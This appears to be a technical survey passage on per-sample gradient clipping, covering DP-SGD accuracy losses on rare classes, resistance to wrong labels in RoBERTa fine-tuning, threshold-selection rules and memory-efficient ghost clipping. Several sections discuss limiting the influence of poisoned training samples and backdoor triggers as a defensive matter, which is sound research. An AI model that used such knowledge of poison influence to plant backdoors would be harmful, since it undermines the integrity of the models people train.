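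The gradient lengths help explain the loss of accuracy on the 8s. In ordinary training, the average gradient of the 8s started at a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the other digits, and the averages for all digits fell below 1 within ten epochs. With clipping, the average for the 8s started at 116 and took 50 epochs to fall below 20. A threshold of 1 cuts a gradient of length 20 to a twentieth of its length. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that the model still learned the 8s fairly well because their gradients could change parts of the model that other digits don't affect. But this is one small experiment, and noise without clipping also reduced accuracy on the 8s to 93%, so the result is weak evidence of how much clipping usually reduces accuracy.

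The largest reported accuracy losses come from clipping and noise together. In one test in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), DP-SGD, which does both, lowered accuracy by 68 percentage points on a rare class and by 7 on the common classes. On two other data sets, the minority group did not always lose more accuracy than the majority. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) notes that earlier research linked unequal losses to groups with larger gradients. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) found that a smaller clipping threshold can delay the accuracy gap between groups. This happens because DP-SGD's noise is proportional to the threshold, so a defender who adds no noise doesn't get the benefit.

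Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, measure how much of each class's gradient survives clipping. They call this the retained weight of class $y$:

$$w_y(C) = \frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}\min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right),$$

where $n_y$ is the number of samples with that label. It is 1 if the program clips none of them. When they fine-tuned image models on photographs of 397 kinds of scene, a small threshold left the hard classes with much less weight than the easy ones. A larger threshold recovered accuracy on the hard classes and slightly lowered it on the easy ones. All these runs included noise, but the retained weight itself measures only clipping.

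Clipping can also help a model learn clean data. In Nobile and Grohs's image-classification test on CIFAR-100, per-sample clipping at a threshold of 45 raised accuracy on the training images from 81% to 89% and also raised accuracy on the test images. They suggest that a few images with very large gradients had been disrupting training. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in each class, so the test could not show whether clipping makes rare classes harder to learn.

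### Wrong labels and ambiguous samples

Gollapudi and colleagues tested whether clipping reduces the effect of wrong labels in language-model fine-tuning. They trained RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million parameters, to classify text, using at most 512 samples per class. They used a gradient-free method, which needs only the loss. For each batch, the program draws a random direction $u$, moves the parameters slightly forward and backward along it, and measures how the loss on each sample changes:

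$$v_i = \frac{L_i(\theta + \lambda u) - L_i(\theta - \lambda u)}{2\lambda}.$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on sample $i$ and $\lambda$ is a small step. The program limits each $v_i$ to between $-C$ and $C$, averages the results over the batch, and moves the parameters along $u$ to reduce the loss.

On average over random directions, this clipping multiplies each sample's gradient by $2\Phi(C/\|g_i\|) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor is 0.997 when the gradient's norm is $C/3$, 0.68 when it is $C$, and 0.26 when it is $3C$. The method therefore acts like ordinary per-sample clipping without a sharp cut-off.

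In SNLI, the main data set, each sample is a pair of sentences labelled according to whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. When Gollapudi and colleagues replaced 30% of the training labels with wrong ones, the model was 73.7% accurate with clipping and 68.1% without. At 10% and 30% wrong labels, the program clipped the mislabelled samples much more often than the others. At 50%, clipping no longer improved accuracy.

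The advantage may disappear because clipping relies on mislabelled samples having longer residuals than correctly labelled ones, and this difference shrinks as wrong labels become more common. Suppose the wrong labels are split evenly between the other two classes, and the model can learn only how often each label occurs. With 10% wrong labels, it gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and each other class 0.05. A mislabelled sample's residual is then 10.7 times as long as a correctly labelled one's. This ratio falls to 3.0 at 30% wrong labels, 1.5 at 50% and 0.9 at 70%.

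Clipping also helped on the original labels. Unclipped training averaged 80.9% accuracy on SNLI over five runs, compared with 82.6–83.0% for well-chosen combinations of threshold and learning rate. Batch clipping reached only 81.1%. In single runs with ordinary gradients, accuracy rose slightly, from 87.8% without clipping to 88.2% with per-sample clipping and 88.6% with batch clipping.

Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the gain on the original labels to samples that were already mislabelled or ambiguous. One frequently clipped sample paired a caption about an excavator with the claim that a child was there, and was labelled "follows". Another paired a caption about a brightly lit Asian city with the claim that there were people in front of brightly lit buildings, which is open to interpretation. Each sample appeared about 417 times in training, and the program clipped the excavator sample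 389 times and the city sample 386 times. We therefore cannot tell from the number of times a sample is clipped whether its label is wrong or debatable.

To separate the two causes, they divided a training set with 10% wrong labels into three parts. They defined difficult samples as those with unchanged labels that the program had clipped more than 375 times, and easy samples as the remaining ones with unchanged labels. They then retrained the model on four combinations and measured its accuracy, in percent:

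| Training data | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Easy samples | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Easy and difficult | 80.4 | 81.3 |
| Easy and mislabelled | 78.3 | 79.1 |
| All three | 77.6 | 79.4 |

Without clipping, adding the difficult samples reduced accuracy by about a point, so suppressing them doesn't seem to reduce accuracy here. But accuracy varied by about 0.8 points between the earlier runs, so the difference could be chance if each figure comes from a single run. Suppressing the samples could also reduce accuracy on rare kinds of sentence without lowering the average.

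The difficult samples were useful because they kept the model from becoming too confident. When Gollapudi and colleagues removed them, the share of the unclipped model's predictions with confidence above 0.93 rose from about 23% to 53%. Clipping has a similar effect because it weakens the penalty for being confidently wrong. On the original SNLI labels, the calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.02 without clipping to 0.11 at a threshold of 50 and 0.14 at a threshold of 10. This matters if people use the model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

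These results are limited evidence about poisons. The wrong labels were random, while an attacker can choose samples whose errors reinforce one another or whose labels are correct. The runs with wrong labels also used the gradient-free method, in which clipping limits the randomness of each step as well as the influence of each sample. The clipped runs could therefore use a learning rate ten times as high as the unclipped runs, so part of the gain may come from faster learning. But the unclipped runs on the original labels reached a lower training loss, so slow training probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

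### Rules for choosing the threshold

If the threshold $C$ is larger than the norm of every poison gradient, clipping leaves those gradients unchanged. If $C$ is smaller than the norm of every gradient in the batch, clipping gives them all the same norm, and lowering $C$ further only makes the steps smaller. In the worked batch, the useful range for $C$ is therefore between 0.05 and 0.95.

A threshold that is too low can also reduce accuracy on ordinary data, as Oprea and Jagielski found at their lowest threshold.

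Most advice on choosing $C$ comes from privacy research, which has a different goal. In DP-SGD, a lower threshold reduces the added noise but distorts the gradient more, and Rehn and colleagues derive the threshold that brings the clipped, noisy gradient closest to the true one. Without noise, any threshold that clips nothing is optimal by that standard. A trainer who clips only to limit poisons has to weigh the distortion against the poisons' influence, which depends on attacks the trainer may not know about.

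Abadi and colleagues suggest setting $C$ to the median length of the unclipped gradients during training. An attacker can hardly change the median. If 1% of the samples are poisons with very long gradients, it moves only to the 50.5th percentile of the clean lengths. An average is much less safe, because one extremely long gradient can raise it as far as the attacker likes. In the worked batch, the median is 0.05, so this rule limits the poison as much as possible but leaves each unusual clean sample with a sixteenth of its gradient.

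Other rules use a different quantile or update it during training. In adaptive clipping, which Rehn and colleagues describe, the program keeps estimating $C$ from a quantile of the gradient lengths. One simple way to do this is

$$C \leftarrow C\,e^{-\alpha(b - q)},$$

where $b$ is the fraction of gradients in the batch no longer than $C$, $q$ is the fraction the trainer wants, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $q = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, a batch with 90% of its gradients below the threshold lowers $C$ by about 8%.

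The target quantile has to be low enough for the threshold to clip the poisons. If poisons make up 10% of the data and have the longest gradients, a threshold at the 99th percentile clips only a tenth of them. Rehn and colleagues add that quantile rules can work poorly when gradient lengths form two separate groups. In the worked batch, for example, moving from the 94th to the 95th percentile raises $C$ from 0.05 to 0.8. Gollapudi and colleagues also tried limits based on the ranked values within each batch, which reached only 81.1% on SNLI, about the same as batch clipping.

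A trainer can also find the threshold by experiment. *How to DP-fy ML* recommends training without noise and finding the smallest $C$ that only slightly reduces performance. Rehn and colleagues object that adding noise later changes the gradient lengths, but this doesn't matter to a trainer who never adds noise. That trainer should still check accuracy on the smallest groups as well as average accuracy. The search also doesn't test whether the threshold stops a backdoor, because ordinary validation data don't contain the trigger.

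A threshold that works for one model may not work for another. Rehn and colleagues found that stronger pretrained models and easier data sets allowed smaller thresholds. Updating all the parameters of a large model required larger thresholds, because gradients with more entries tend to be longer. Many papers nevertheless use a fixed value such as 0.1 or 1.

*Automatic Clipping* (2022) reports that very small thresholds often give the best results in private training if the trainer also adjusts the learning rate. Every gradient exceeded the threshold at every step in one text-generation experiment with GPT-2, and about 20–60% did in text classification. Rehn and colleagues found that the automatic method, which gives all samples nearly equal weight, roughly matched a tuned threshold on easy tasks but did clearly worse on hard ones.

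### Learning rate and shrinking gradients

When the program clips every gradient, the step depends only on the learning rate times the threshold, $\eta C$, so halving $C$ and doubling $\eta$ leaves the step unchanged. Gollapudi and colleagues found this pattern with the gradient-free method, where the best results had $\eta C = 0.0005$ across a wide range of thresholds. They did not find it with ordinary gradients, where accuracy at a threshold of 100 stayed above 85% while the learning rate varied by a factor of 200.

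When the program clips only some gradients, changing the threshold and changing the learning rate have different effects. Suppose a trainer lowers $C$ from 0.2 to 0.05 in the worked batch and quadruples the learning rate. Under plain gradient descent, the poison moves the model as far per step as before, but each ordinary clean sample moves it four times as far, so the poison's share of the update falls. A trainer who tests several thresholds at one learning rate therefore can't tell whether a low threshold fails because it suppresses useful samples or because the steps are too short. Some programs divide each clipped gradient by $C$, which limits its length to 1 at any threshold and lets the trainer set the step size separately.

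The effect of a fixed threshold also changes as gradients shrink. In Gollapudi and colleagues' runs with thresholds of 5 or less, the program at first clipped 60 to 64 of the 64 samples in each batch. That number fell over about the first 4,000 steps, and at thresholds between 0.1 and 1 it averaged 32 to 34 over the whole run. Samples therefore had nearly equal influence early in training, while those the model still fitted poorly had more influence later.

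This change can increase the influence of poisons that the model doesn't learn. Suppose 99 clean gradients shrink from 0.05 to 0.01 during retraining while one poison gradient stays long. With $C$ fixed at 0.05, the poison's share of the summed length rises from 1% to 4.8%. Lowering $C$ to 0.01 brings the share back to 1%, but also suppresses any clean samples the model hasn't learned yet.

Ye and colleagues faced the same choice with their adjustable threshold. They aim for a set ratio between the gradients of mislabelled and clean samples, because only minimising the influence of mislabelled samples would mean clipping almost everything, and the model would underfit. A simpler rule that lowered the threshold at a constant rate averaged 68.4% accuracy in the same tests, which was better than a fixed threshold but worse than their method.

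### What to record during a run

To judge a threshold $C$, a trainer must know which gradients it shortens. The most useful record is the distribution of gradient lengths before clipping, such as the 10th, 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles in each epoch. The fraction of samples clipped shows where $C$ lies in that distribution. If that fraction is near zero, clipping leaves almost every gradient unchanged, and if it is near one, all samples have almost equal influence.

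Recording the retained weight for each class shows which classes clipping suppresses most. A low value can mean that a class is hard or that it contains poisons, since an attacker's samples count toward the class on their label. The trainer can then look at the samples clipped most often, and may recognise a wrong label or a strange trigger phrase, but would probably not notice a poison with a correct label.

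Direction needs more care, because the cosine between a sample's gradient and the batch mean is misleading if the mean includes that sample. In the earlier batch of 99 clean samples and one poison, the poison's gradient is perpendicular to the clean sum, but its cosine with the mean of the whole batch is 0.69 because it makes up so much of that mean. Comparing each gradient with the mean of the others avoids this problem, though most clean gradients are also nearly perpendicular to one another.

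The program doesn't have to store every gradient to compute these cosines. If $\bar g$ is the batch's mean gradient, moving the parameters slightly along $\bar g$ and then against it gives

$$g_i \cdot \bar g \approx \frac{L_i(\theta + \lambda \bar g) - L_i(\theta - \lambda \bar g)}{2\lambda}.$$

Subtracting $\|g_i\|^2/B$ removes the sample's own contribution to the mean, and dividing by the lengths then gives the cosine. This takes two extra evaluations of the loss per sample, so a trainer might do it only for occasional batches.

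Accuracy on rare groups is the most direct check, but it requires enough test samples. If a model is 95% accurate on a group, 50 test samples give a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a four-point loss, like the one on the rare 8s, could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is about 0.7 points.

### The cost of measuring every gradient

Storing a separate gradient for each sample takes a lot of memory. For a model with a billion parameters, one gradient in 32-bit numbers takes 4 gigabytes, so a batch of 64 would need 256. Current methods avoid this by computing only the lengths. As Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, describe it, the usual procedure has three steps:

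1. Run backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients layer by layer, to find the length of each sample's gradient.
2. Multiply each sample's loss by $\min(1, C/\|g_i\|)$.
3. Run backpropagation again on the sum of these losses.

Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies its gradient by the same constant, so the second run produces the sum of the clipped gradients directly. According to *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a technique called book-keeping needs only one run.

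Ghost clipping finds the lengths from numbers the program already has after backpropagation. If $a_t$ is a layer's input at token $t$ and $\delta_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output there, the squared length of that layer's gradient is

$$\|g\|^2 = \sum_{s,t} (a_s \cdot a_t)(\delta_s \cdot \delta_t).$$

With a single token, this is the product of lengths used earlier for the last layer. With $T$ tokens, the program must store two $T \times T$ tables, which take a lot of memory for long texts.

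Ullah and colleagues instead multiply the gradient by a small random matrix and estimate its length from the result. The table applies their memory formulas to one text and the largest type of linear layer in Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. It gives the extra numbers the program has to store:

| Method | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Build the layer's gradient | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
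| Ghost clipping | 0.5 million | 33.6 million |
| Random estimate | 0.3 million | 0.4 million |

In tests on texts of 4,096 tokens, the random estimate reduced peak memory by 15–40%, depending on the layer. At the weakest privacy setting, training with the estimate gave 96.4% accuracy on a news-classification task, compared with 96.3% for exact clipping.

Clipping by estimated length makes the limit on each sample approximate. With the random matrix size used, the estimate is typically off by at most about 12%, so some clipped gradients end up slightly longer than $C$. Private training needs slightly more noise to compensate. The error matters little to a trainer who only wants to limit poisons when a poison gradient is many times as long as the clean ones.

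Ghost clipping can also be inexact. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) notes that the method assumes the layers' contributions to the gradient's squared length add up. This fails when a language model uses the same matrix for its first and last layers. If the two layers' gradients both have length 1 and point the same way, their sum has length 2, but the method computes 1.41. The clipped gradient would then be 41% longer than the threshold allows.

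Storing a separate gradient for each sample is much easier when training only LoRA adapters. A rank-16 adapter on the layer in the table has 163,840 parameters, about 1% as many as the layer itself, so the per-sample gradients often fit in memory.
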